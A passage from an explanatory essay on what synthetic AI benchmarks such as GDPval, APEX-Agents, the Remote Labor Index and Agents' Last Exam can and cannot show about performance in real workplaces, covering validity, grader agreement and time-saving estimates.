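# Synthetic benchmarks and real deployment: what a model evaluation can show about work in organisations

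## What a test score is meant to show about real work

A language model is an AI system that reads and produces text. Companies increasingly use these models as agents, which act over many steps with tools such as files, databases or a web browser. A firm considering an agent for a job will usually look first at its scores on benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Many benchmarks are synthetic task suites, meaning that their builders wrote or assembled the tasks for testing and no employee ever faced them in live work. A suite may include invented companies and records, and a simulated user, which is a second language model that plays the customer, patient or colleague.

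Deployment evidence comes from observing a model as real users use it for real purposes, through logs, incident reports, staged rollouts and field trials. It is slower and messier to collect than benchmark results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the science, describes an "evaluation gap" between results before release and performance in the world, and warns that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. The size and direction of the gap for a particular test depend on what the test left out.

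### Why testers invent the work

Cost and speed are the obvious reasons for using automated benchmarks. The US standards institute NIST, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), describes them as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but says they cannot meet every evaluation objective.

Privacy is a harder problem. An agent that will work with customer records needs to be tested on records of that kind, but real ones are confidential. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026) considers the alternatives. Software vendors' trial systems hold little data and no history. Hand-built test companies cover only one or two systems and are expensive to extend. Neither gives the tester an answer key. The benchmark therefore uses a company generated entirely by a program. The program takes four parameters (industry, size, business model and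 the set of business applications) and a random seed, and the same inputs always produce the same fictional firm. The agent can read the records but cannot alter them, so it cannot corrupt the data used to grade it.

Invented records can be linked to one another as real ones are. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes five fictional organisations, including a hotel chain and a digital bank, with no real customers or employees. An invented retail order, for example, leads to an invented customer, a payment and a delivery history. These links let a grader tell a correct action from a similar-looking one on the wrong record.

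Invented settings can supply the correct answers to a test, which matters as much as protecting privacy. A real bank knows only which laundered transfers were caught, while the builder of a simulated bank knows all of them because they put the launderers there. *Argo-Bench* (2026) points to simulators that supply such answers for money laundering and for patient records. Invented settings are also safe, since an agent that wipes a fictional ledger harms nobody. They are repeatable too, so two models can serve the identical customer, which is not possible with live customers.

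Synthetic tests involve abstraction, which means leaving out features of the real setting, on purpose or unnoticed. *SynthCorp* (2026), which describes a platform for generating fictional enterprises, acknowledges that every simulation has a boundary between what is in scope and what is not. The aim was to test how agents find the right tables and interpret business terms in a large database, so the platform puts the complexity into the structure and description of the data and treats the actual values as much less important. Readers can allow for a stated choice like this when they interpret a score, which is harder to do when nobody noticed what was left out.

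Constructed tasks are common in language-model benchmarks. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading research conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, while 40.7% used constructed tasks, such as questions about a fictional conversation, and 28.5% used only constructed tasks. The sample ends in 2024, so it misses the workplace tests that have appeared since.

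### From "80% on these tasks" to "this job, here"

Suppose an insurer reads that a model correctly handled 80% of the claims in a synthetic test suite, and wants to conclude that the model will handle claims in the insurer's own office. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) write this kind of inference as M ∧ A → I, where the measurement M supports the inference I only together with a set of assumptions A. If one assumption is false, the inference can fail, however good the evidence for the others. For the insurer, A includes at least five assumptions.

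The 80% is the model's average over the tasks in the suite. It is a fair estimate of the model's average over a wider population of tasks if the test tasks are a random sample from that population, there are enough of them, and the developer did not train the model on them. Many suites fall short on random sampling. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks took their tasks only from readily available data, and that another 27.0% did so in part. They give the example of a mathematics exam taken without calculators, where the numbers are chosen to be easy to work with by hand, so a good score is a poor guide to how a model handles larger ones. In the insurer's case, the suite may have a different case mix, or shares of routine and irregular claims, from the office. A model that gets nine in ten routine claims right and four in ten irregular ones scores 80% on a suite where one claim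 in five is irregular, and 65% in an office where half of them are. A test writer who starts from the normal procedure can easily write too few edge cases, which are the irregular cases that the procedure does not fit.

The setting of a test may also differ from the workplace. A test suite may keep its insurance claims in one tidy database, while an insurer has three, plus a shared mailbox and some unwritten rules. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) lists five things that can change between a test and a workplace: the object under test, the population of cases, the operating conditions, the outcome recorded, and the period. The object can change even when its name stays the same. A base model, the same model connected to a company database, a finished application with a citation checker, and a memo that a lawyer has reviewed are four different objects, so a score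 for the base model doesn't measure the quality of the reviewed memo.

The insurer also has to assume that the success rate will be about the same with real claimants as with simulated ones. A simulated claimant usually keeps to a script, while a real one may lose the policy number, misread the question, or want something that the policy forbids.

The insurer also relies on the grading. A test grader compares the model's output with a stored answer or checks it against a rubric, or list of criteria, and the insurer assumes that whatever passes the test would pass in the office. ImageNet, an older photo-labelling benchmark, shows how odd the results of grading can be. Its organisers counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that for a picture of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate",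 "shovel" and "fan" earned full marks. Two other breeds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign earned nothing, although all five would be sensible guesses for a photo of a dog in a street.

The last assumption is that higher test accuracy leads to better outcomes. The insurer wants correct letters so that valid claims are paid on time and few disputes follow. Reynolds notes that a rise of 0.10 in test accuracy is not the same as a fall of 0.10 in the rate of defects or in clients' losses, even though all three fit on a scale from zero to one. Somebody has to measure how test accuracy relates to the other two.

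Sound evidence for each step between a test score and real work may still not support the whole argument if the steps were studied separately. Reynolds gives a hypothetical example from legal research. In one study, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the texts. In another, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from an application that searches a database. Suppose the application also overlooks a controlling precedent on one request in five, and nothing in the draft reveals the omission. A fifth of the reviewed memos would then leave the firm with a serious defect. Neither study would reveal this, because the first involved no search and the lawyers in the second were looking only for fabrications. In a similar real case, vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (false or invented statements) because the tools searched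 authoritative databases. A study by Magesh and colleagues, which Reynolds cites, later measured hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

A subtler failure can occur even when two studies cover the same systems and the same requests. Write B for a system's benchmark score, D for the defects in its draft and Z for the defects that remain after review. Then

P(Z | B) = Σ_d P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

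The probability of a final result Z given a benchmark score B is the sum of P(D | B) × P(Z | D, B) over every possible state D of the draft. A study of drafts supplies P(D | B), but a study of reviewers typically supplies only P(Z | D). Using that in place of P(Z | D, B) is safe if, once the defect is known, the benchmark score gives no further information about whether the reviewer will catch it. That may well be false, since high-scoring systems may make more fluent mistakes and reviewers may trust fluent mistakes more. In that case, using the average catch rate makes the top-ranked systems look better than they are.

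An organisation can avoid most of this by sampling its own requests, running the complete workflow on them, including review, and counting the defects in the output. Reynolds calls this replacement, because the local evidence replaces the long inference from the benchmark. This evidence can justify a decision about the one workflow tested, but it does not settle whether the model has any general legal ability, and it does not confirm the benchmark. The firm also has to bear the expense, delay and privacy problems that a synthetic suite would have avoided.

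### Content, predictive and construct validity

Psychologists who design hiring tests have dealt for decades with the same inference from test scores to real work, and AI researchers have borrowed their vocabulary. Under US federal agencies' *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), an employer could defend a test by showing that its content represents important aspects of the job, that its results predict or correlate with important elements of job performance, or that it measures characteristics that matter for doing the job well. The guidelines' legal standing is now in doubt, though the distinctions between these kinds of evidence do not depend on it. NT Lakis, a law firm, reports in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* that the federal personnel office dropped its references to the guidelines as of 31 July 2026, after a Justice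 Department opinion that their framework is inconsistent with the main federal law on job discrimination.

Content validity is how well a test's items cover the work it is said to represent. If a "poetry" benchmark contains no haiku, for example, a high score gives no information about haiku (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026, *BenchBrowser*). *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) shows that gaps can be much larger, citing a mapping of 194,955 benchmark questions onto the model capabilities that matter under the European Union's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned the tendency to hallucinate and 31.2% the reliability of performance. No questions concerned evading human oversight or self-replication. Practitioners can judge content validity by reading the items. This is a large part of expert validation, in which practitioners review whether tasks, answers and grading criteria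 are realistic and correct. Curation, which means selecting, cleaning and correcting items before use, can then fix some of the problems they find.

Predictive validity is how well test scores forecast a later outcome measured outside the test. Establishing it requires data on that outcome, so reading the test items is not enough. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) examined whether scores on tests of common sense helped to forecast how models would do on other tasks that depend on what a speaker means in context. Two of the tests, False Beliefs and TRIP, did help, even for families of models that were not used to fit the forecast, but results across the whole set were uneven. Reworked versions of older benchmarks predicted little better than the originals. The outcomes in the study were also tests, so it did not examine whether any of these scores predict performance in a workplace.

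A test has construct validity if it measures what its name says it measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines a construct as a quantity that nobody can measure directly, as they could a person's height. "Reasoning" and "skill at customer service" are both constructs. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. The makers of BBQ-accuracy present it as a measure of social bias, but its ranking of the models was closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. A good BBQ score may therefore show mostly that a model reasons well.

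The same doubt applies to tests meant to represent paid work. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed twelve benchmarks on one public leaderboard. Four of them were "economic", including GDPval, a set of tasks based on professionals' work. Scores on the academic benchmarks correlated with scores on the economic ones almost as strongly as the economic scores correlated with each other, and the four economic benchmarks formed no distinct statistical factor. Under the best-fitting methods, several factors predicted the economic scores slightly better than one general index did, but the same was true of the academic scores. The analysis used only benchmark scores, so it cannot show whether any of the twelve benchmarks predicts performance in a job.

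Benchmark builders often don't examine whether their tests measure what they are meant to measure. In Bean and colleagues' review of 445 papers, 53.4% offered some evidence of this, known as construct validity, and 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

### Organisational difficulty

Well-specified tasks also tend to remove a kind of difficulty found in workplaces. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton et al., 2026) describes a human resources employee who has to determine the service dates of a group of staff after a merger. Calculating the dates may be trivial, but the answer may depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and some former employees. Some of these sources conflict, some of the information may be confidential, and because there is a deadline, it matters whom the employee asks first.

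Barres and colleagues separate technical difficulty from organisational difficulty. Technical difficulty is what remains when the worker has the objective, the inputs and the authority to act. Organisational difficulty comes from depending on other people's information, approval, timing or interests. The two vary independently. Solving a hard engineering problem from a complete specification is technically demanding but organisationally simple, while the service dates are technically simple but organisationally demanding. The number of people involved is a poor guide to organisational difficulty, since ten colleagues who work separately may need little coordination. Drawing on organisation theory, they distinguish six dimensions and check how often each appears in 522 prominent benchmarks.

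| Dimension | What it covers | Benchmarks whose builders claim it (of 522) | Most frequent form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | Whether the task needs, or feeds, the work of others | 19 | A human collaborator or a simulated user (6 each) |
| Information | Who holds the knowledge, whether sources agree, whether anyone can put it into words | 66 | Conflicting sources (25) |
| Authority | Who may request, decide, approve or overrule | 27 | A written policy (11) |
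| Timing | Required order, deadlines, waiting for replies | 34 | An order that a process prescribes (13) |
| Incentives | Whether others want the same result, and what the worker stands to gain or lose | 44 | An adversary or attacker (12) |
| Change | Whether conditions shift while the work is under way | 45 | A system or world that changes by itself (27) |

The sample is meant to reflect what the field pays attention to. It combines 106 benchmarks from two public indices, 321 that major conferences had singled out with an award or a prominent presentation slot, and 166 that at least two of five leading AI companies had reported alongside their flagship models. Because some benchmarks fall into more than one group, the total is 522. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the paper behind each benchmark and coded whether its builders mention, claim or measure each dimension. Builders mention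 a dimension if they discuss it anywhere in the paper, even among the limitations. They claim it if they state that their own tasks, environment or grader contain it. They measure it if they report a separate result for it. For example, if an agent must obtain a manager's approval but a missing approval only counts as a failed task in the overall score, the builders have claimed the authority dimension without measuring it. Nobody can tell from that score whether the agent fails at approvals or at something else.

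Builders mention at least one of the six dimensions for 60% of the benchmarks, claim one for 23% (118 benchmarks, half of which have only a single dimension) and measure one for 16%. The dimensions also take narrow forms. Of the 66 benchmarks with organisational information, only four place the needed knowledge with colleagues. TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm, is one of only two benchmarks in which the tasks of the agent and its colleagues in an organisation depend on each other.

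The share of benchmarks that claim any of the six has risen from one of 49 before 2023 to 42 of 129, or 33%, from January to October 2026. Barres and colleagues caution that part of the rise reflects how benchmarks are selected for the indices, which has lately favoured tests of agents. They also coded 523 conference benchmarks, chosen because their titles and abstracts suggested organisations or games, and found a share of 77%. Tests with organisational content therefore exist, but most of the field's attention goes to others.

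The 23% figure could be too low, because the coding covers papers, not the test environments or the task files, and a task may require an approval that the paper never describes. The model had to support each positive code with a verbatim quotation, which a program then searched for in the paper. A second run on 40 benchmarks agreed with the first on 94% of the claim codes, but this checks only consistency, since the same model can make the same mistake twice. Two of the four authors work for Mercor, a company that builds benchmarks and stands to gain if demand shifts towards new kinds of test. Barres is also the first author of τ²-bench, one of the paper's examples, and discloses this in the paper. More important for anyone deciding about a deployment, the study has no data on how much worse models do when the missing conditions are present, because it only counts what tests contain.

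Benchmark builders also have a legitimate reason to leave those conditions out. If an agent gets the service dates wrong in a company where the handbook is missing and the consultant does not answer, the tester cannot tell whether it failed to calculate the dates or to find the information it needed. Fixing the setting isolates the technical skill, and Barres and colleagues grant that this can be essential. They object that most builders fix the setting at zero difficulty without saying so. They propose keeping the technical task roughly constant while varying one organisational condition at a time, which would show how much each condition lowers performance.

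Evidence from ImageNet gives some support to simplified tests. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that when researchers rebuilt its test set using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed the same. Other image collections gave a similar result. A simplified test may therefore be a decent way to choose between two models but a poor way to predict how often either will succeed. It is uncertain how far this applies to office work, because those studies changed the images and labels and did not include workplace steps such as waiting for a manager's approval. Even if rankings do carry over, an insurer deciding whether to deploy a model at all needs its absolute success rate. GDPval illustrates both the value and the limits of a fixed setting, because its tasks come from real professional work but the model does them alone, with the relevant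 materials supplied at the start.

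## GDPval: what a panel of experts can confirm

OpenAI published GDPval in September 2025 to measure how well models produce the reports, spreadsheets, slides and other files that professionals make at work. It is named after gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces, because OpenAI's researchers chose which occupations to include by their economic weight. Professionals wrote and reviewed the tasks and judged the results, so GDPval is a good case for examining how much expert validation can establish.

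### How OpenAI built the task suite

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose the 44 occupations in *GDPval* from the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% to US GDP. From each sector they took the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay, except in retail trade, which supplied only four. They drew each occupation's tasks from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label each task as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its list, with extra weight for tasks that are frequent, important and relevant to the occupation. The final list includes software developers, lawyers, registered nurses, concierges and police supervisors. Workers in the 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

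OpenAI then recruited people from these occupations who had at least four years of experience. On average, they had 14. Applicants had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz, and OpenAI chose fewer than one in ten to write tasks for the full set.

Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, the finished work that the professional produced in response. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, summarises one example, in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quotation for a prospective client. The model receives the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, and must find the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web and return an Excel file. The average task takes a professional about seven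 hours. According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), some deliverables are actual pieces of work, while others are constructed in a similar way.

OpenAI's models then screened each task for obvious problems, such as a missing file or a request too simple to count as professional work, but the task writers could ignore the models' suggestions. Each task also had at least three human reviews, and five on average. A generalist first checked that the task followed the project's rules. A reviewer from the same occupation then assessed whether it was representative of the job and whether a colleague could complete it with the materials supplied. Another expert sent the task back for changes until it was good enough.

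Most of the reviewers came from the same pool as the writers. OpenAI's researchers read the early tasks, chose the writers whose work they thought best, and trained them as reviewers. This probably made the tasks more consistent, but it also meant that the reviewers shared the writers' idea of a good task and were not well placed to notice if that idea was too narrow.

The finished suite has 1,320 tasks, or 30 for each occupation. OpenAI released 220 of them, five for each occupation, as a "gold" subset, and the published scores come from this subset.

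### How graders compare a model with a professional

The graders are also professionals from the relevant occupation. They see the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, which they rank from best to worst. In the original study, each model attempted every gold task three times and three people graded each attempt, so each model had nine comparisons per task. A comparison took more than an hour on average. The main score is the share of comparisons in which the grader thought the model's work was better than the professional's (a win) or equally good (a tie).

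The comparison was not perfectly blind. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude models often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the style, so some graders may have guessed which deliverable came from a model.

To measure how far graders agreed, they gave each judgement a value H of 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders of the same deliverable is

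A = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

so one grader's win and another's tie count as half an agreement. The average was 70.8%. OpenAI also trained a model to do the grading, and its average agreement with human graders was 65.7%.

These percentages look better than they are, because two graders can agree by chance. If a model is about as good as the professionals and nobody declares a tie, two graders choosing at random would agree half the time. If a model loses nine comparisons in ten, two graders who ignored the work and randomly picked the human version 90% of the time would agree in 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1²). Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for the weakest models, which they attribute to weak work being easier to tell from a professional's. Chance agreement would also be higher for those models. Human agreement of 71% on work by strong models means that competent professionals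 often disagree about which of two deliverables is better. A single verdict is therefore not very informative, though averaging many comparisons smooths out much of the disagreement.

The automatic grader also agreed less with human experts when it judged the stronger OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that language models tend to favour their own output. It could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, such as those that require finding music online. OpenAI offers it as a cheap approximation but still recommends human graders.

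A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were catastrophic, meaning that real use could do serious harm, as with a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In another 23%, the new expert disagreed with the original grader and preferred the model's work. In the remaining ratings, a little under half, the model's work was usable but the professional's was stronger. Two models with the same win rate could differ in how serious their losses are, which would matter a great deal to an employer.

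### From 48% to 85% in seven months

When GDPval came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result, with 47.6% wins or ties. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham put the top score at 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), from GPT-5.2 Pro. The newest score is GPT-5.5's 84.9%, reported on 23 April 2026 in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). OpenAI owns the benchmark and sells the model, though the same announcement lists a competitor, Claude Opus 4.7, at 80.3%.

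OpenAI has not published a comparable figure for its later flagship models. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), from July, reports results on GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. According to the news site EconoTimes (2026), OpenAI gave no GDPval result at all for GPT-6 Astra. GDPval-AA produces Elo ratings, which rank models by comparing them with one another. When Brand and Burnham examined it, a language model did the judging and the comparison included no human work, so the ratings cannot show how often a model matches a professional.

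A small part of the improvement may not come from greater skill. More than half of GDPval tasks involve research on the live web, and Brand and Burnham found that about 5% assume a date that has since passed. One task is to analyse the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still in the future. A model tested in 2026 can look up what happened. This affects too few tasks to explain a rise of 37 percentage points, so most of the gain must come from better work or from work that graders like better.

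### What the experts' approval covers

The review gives good evidence that GDPval tasks resemble tasks in the occupation. Experts rated how representative each task was, and the gold subset averaged 4.5 out of 5. There is also good evidence that the tasks are solvable, because a professional produced a deliverable and a reviewer confirmed that a colleague could do the same from the materials. The grading study shows that professionals can judge the results, though they disagree a fair amount.

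All of this evidence concerns tasks that are in the suite. A standard statistic from test design, the content validity index, has the same limit. Experts rate how relevant each item is to the subject of the test, usually on a four-point scale, and the index for an item is the share who give it one of the top two ratings:

CVI = (experts who rate the item relevant) / (all experts who rate it)

If five of six experts consider an item relevant, its index is 5/6, or 0.83. The index for a whole test is usually the average over its items.

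Suppose an insurer commissions a suite of 100 claims tasks, and five of six experienced claims handlers approve each task, giving the suite an index of 0.83. A fifth of the office's work consists of disputed claims, in which the handler has to negotiate with a garage or another insurer, but the suite contains none. Leaving them out doesn't change the index, and neither would leaving out half the office's work, because the handlers rate only the tasks in the suite.

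The missing work distorts the score in the same way as an unrepresentative case mix. If the suite leaves out disputed claims and these make up a fifth of the work, a model that succeeds on 85% of the covered claims but fails at all the disputed ones has an overall success rate of only 68%. The insurer could ask the same six handlers what the suite leaves out, and they would probably think of disputed claims at once. They would be less reliable on how common these claims are, since people tend to remember awkward cases. The office's records are a better source for the frequency.

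GDPval also has good tasks but an unrepresentative mix of them. It used O*NET's figures on how often workers perform each task to select occupations, but then gave every occupation the same number of test tasks. Concierges and registered nurses have five tasks each, so they count equally in the overall score. Equal weighting is reasonable for a broad survey of occupations, but the score does not estimate success across the economy's actual workload, let alone one hospital's.

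GDPval's coverage depends on how finely one divides the work. The gold subset involves 26 of the 41 broad work activities in O*NET, or 63%, but only 208 of 1,470 specific tasks, or 14%. The 14% counts tasks rather than working time, and some of the missing tasks may be rare or physical. The full set has six times as many test tasks and presumably covers more. But GDPval can cover most broad work activities without covering most of what an employer's staff do.

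Patwardhan and colleagues deliberately excluded physical work and tasks that rely on personally identifiable information, proprietary software, communication between people or extensive tacit knowledge. This may still leave a good part of a film editor's job, but nurses and police supervisors spend much of the day on the excluded work. A high score on "registered nurses" is therefore evidence about care plans and other documents, and about very little else in nursing.

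The choice of sectors can also be disputed. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that it is a mistake to build a general benchmark around shares of GDP or O*NET occupations, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors. Their benchmark covers chip design, cybersecurity and finance, among others, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The better selection depends on what one wants to know about the economy or about AI progress. Neither benchmark contains the mix of cases that the insurer's own office handles.

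### Shorter instructions and the cost of checking

Experts judged the instructions in 89% of the gold tasks to be well specified, meaning about as clear and detailed as instructions in real work. Yet Patwardhan and colleagues list precise specification among the benchmark's limitations, because people at work often have to find out what the task is before they can start. The two statements are compatible because an expert can recognise a prompt as the kind of brief a good manager might write without knowing how often managers write briefs that good.

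The researchers tested the effect of vaguer instructions by shortening the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length. The shorter versions left out details such as where in the files to find certain data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Human experts graded GPT-5's work on both versions, and it did worse with the shorter prompts, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. Since the tasks stayed the same and only the prompts changed, this suggests that complete instructions make GDPval scores higher than they would be in an office where people give vague ones.

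The experiment used an earlier version of the gold subset and a 2025 model, so the size of the effect may have changed. It also changed only the written instructions. The model still had all the reference files, and the missing information did not depend on an absent colleague or a client who had not yet decided what to ask for. OpenAI's announcement gives the example of a lawyer who might need to talk to a client before deciding whether a legal brief is the right thing to write, a conversation that no version of GDPval tests.

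An organisation also wants to know what happens to its costs and its output. The researchers made a rough estimate for a simple procedure, in which a professional asks the model once, checks the result, and does the task by hand if the result is not good enough. If H is the time the task takes by hand, M the model's time, R the time needed for checking and w the model's win rate, the expected time is

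T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

On the gold tasks, the professional's time by hand (H) averaged 404 minutes and review time (R) averaged 109. GPT-5 on its own was about 90 times as fast as a professional, so its time (M) was about 4.5 minutes, and its win rate (without ties) was 39%. The expected time is then roughly 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. The professional would finish 1.12 times as fast as without the model, far less than the 90-fold speedup of the model alone. With GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of comparisons, the procedure would take longer than doing the work by hand.

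Better models would raise the estimated gain, but even if their work never needed redoing, 109 minutes of checking would keep it below 404/109, or 3.7 times. Staff might learn to check faster, or an employer might decide that some work needs no checking. The estimate also leaves out the time organisations spend reviewing human work, which understates the gain, and the damage from catastrophic mistakes, which overstates it. The checking times come from graders in a study, who did not have to answer to a client for errors they missed. Only measurements from a workplace that uses the model could show which of these matters most.

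### Why models scored 74% on one suite and 4% on another

At the time of Brand and Burnham's review, models scored far lower on two other benchmarks of paid work. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients on Upwork. APEX-Agents, from Mercor, has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Mercor has a commercial interest in demand for new tests.

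| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Professionals devised them | Professionals devised them, and language models helped to make them harder | Freelancers had completed them for clients |
| Material supplied | Only what the task needs | Much more than the task needs | Only what the task needs |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
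| Typical output | Office files | Text, in about 90% of tasks | Images, video, 3D models, audio |
| Grading | Experts compare it with a professional's work | A language model checks it against a rubric | Experts compare it with the freelancer's work |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

The rest of the table does not support reading the bottom row as evidence that scores fall sharply as tests get closer to real work. The Remote Labor Index has the most realistic origin, but its working conditions are as tidy as GDPval's, with a complete brief and only the files that the project needs. Brand and Burnham point out that this suits freelance work, where the client usually hands over a self-contained project. Clutter therefore cannot explain the gap of 70 percentage points between the two tests.

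The kind of output is a more likely explanation. The Remote Labor Index uses projects that graders could evaluate by looking or listening, so it leans towards multimedia. One public task asks for a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features, which the freelancer reported spending 60 hours on. Another asks for an arrangement of *Singing in the Rain* for a particular list of instruments. Brand and Burnham found the 4% unsurprising because the projects are long and models are generally weak at anything other than text.

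GDPval's own results support the part about length. Models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours, and their win rate fell steadily as tasks got longer. File format has a less obvious effect. In the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons when the deliverable was plain text, but 46% for PDFs and 48% for PowerPoint files, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the plain-text tasks come from different occupations and involve different kinds of work, so one cannot conclude that text is harder. But the result shows that having to produce a visual file is not enough to bring a score down to 4%, since animating a product and laying out a slide are different skills.

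The available tools also limited the models. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 do not run on the Linux desktop that the Remote Labor Index used, so the models had to use free alternatives. In another setup, they were strongly encouraged to use a particular video generator that had trouble rendering text, and the garbled words were counted as the tested model's errors. The earliest runs also had a one-hour limit and little preinstalled software. The organisers later extended the limit and installed more programs, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%. The time limit and missing software were therefore not the main obstacle, although better access to professional tools might still have helped.

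These scores are ten months old, and some of the weaknesses behind them have since shrunk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 95.9% on BenchCAD, a benchmark for computer-aided design, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 4% should not be taken as a measure of what models can do with design work now.

APEX-Agents is a better test of the effect of clutter, because its file systems contain duplicates, half-finished projects and documents about unrelated companies. Its tasks are shorter than GDPval's and mostly need a written answer, so length and multimedia cannot explain the difference between 74% and 30%. Some of that difference may come from having to find the right documents. But Mercor's experts also revised the tasks with the help of language models to make them harder, which would lower scores even without clutter. Brand and Burnham could not tell how far these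 revisions had made the tasks unrepresentative of real work.

The agents also had to manage 79 tools, many of which repackage standard programming functions that models already know how to use. Brand and Burnham suspect that a simpler setup would give better results. And the scores measure different things. A model can beat a mediocre human report with a mediocre report, while a rubric requires particular facts regardless of what a human would have written.

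We therefore can't tell how much of the difference between the three scores comes from realism, because too many things change at once. A direct test would run the same APEX-Agents tasks twice, once with the cluttered file system and once with only the relevant files, keeping the tools and grading the same. Since Mercor has made all 480 tasks public, other researchers could do this.

All three suites also omit things that matter in most jobs. The model gets one prompt and returns one set of results. It cannot ask questions or respond to feedback, and it need not consider company policy or strategy. Brand and Burnham expect models that improve on the benchmarks to become more useful in practice, but mainly for separate tasks that people can delegate while they spend more of their time planning and checking. Later evidence from Epoch AI's own office is consistent with this. In *How good are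 Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met the organisation's standard for an employee.

### Agents' Last Exam: completed projects and checkable answers

Agents' Last Exam is a newer benchmark meant to combine GDPval's breadth with real projects and professional software. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built it with more than 250 experts, who contributed completed projects that had taken them days or weeks. It has 1,490 task instances in 55 fields, though 323 of the instances were still awaiting final review when the paper appeared. The agent works on a virtual computer and often has to switch between clicking through specialist programs and writing code.

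Its review process includes checks that GDPval's did not need. Engineers first turn each project into a working test and try it out. A committee of experts then confirms that the reference answer is correct, that the agent has enough context, and that the automatic grading neither fails good work nor passes bad work. The grading check matters because no human looks at the agent's output.

In the first results, agents fully completed an average of less than 1% of the hardest tasks across the common combinations of model and software. The best combination, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex, scored under 10% on that tier and below 50% on the easiest one, although it scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at the command line. OpenAI's figures for the whole benchmark are higher, at 46.9% for GPT-5.5 and, later in 2026, 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra. They probably include partial credit, since 46.9%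 overall would be hard to reach with full passes alone if the tier results are right. Scores also depend on how the test is run. OpenAI listed Claude Fable 5 at 40.5% in July and at 48.7% in the announcement of GPT-6 Astra. A change in the model's settings or in the set of tasks could explain this difference, which is larger than the gap between many competing models.

Because the projects are real, there is less doubt that such work exists and that somebody needed it done. But the experts chose which projects to submit, and reviewers rejected those that did not fit the format, so the collection does not show how often each kind of project comes up. The suite covers all 55 fields, but a field counts as covered even if only its most orderly tasks are included. The evidence from the experts is therefore not enough to support Sun and colleagues' claim that an agent which passes these exams is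 ready for sustained work in the profession.

The grading rules make such a selection likely. Sun and colleagues require an answer that a program can compare with a reference or that graders can check against an unambiguous rubric. Their example of an unsuitable task is "Design an RPG game with monsters", which has no objective target. Reproducing an existing game is suitable, because a program can compare the maps, characters and events with the original. Professional game designers, however, are paid mostly to design new games. GDPval's human graders can compare two original designs, although they agree only 71% of the time. Grading in Agents' Last Exam is more consistent because the benchmark leaves such work out.

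## SWE-bench Verified: what checked data can confirm

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix problems in existing software. Its tasks are problems that programmers met and solved in open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and improve. They were taken from the projects' public records, unlike GDPval's tasks, which professionals devised. The test setting is much simpler than the programmers' own, however. The model gets one written problem and a copy of the code, works alone and submits one answer, which a program grades.

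### How a GitHub issue becomes a test item

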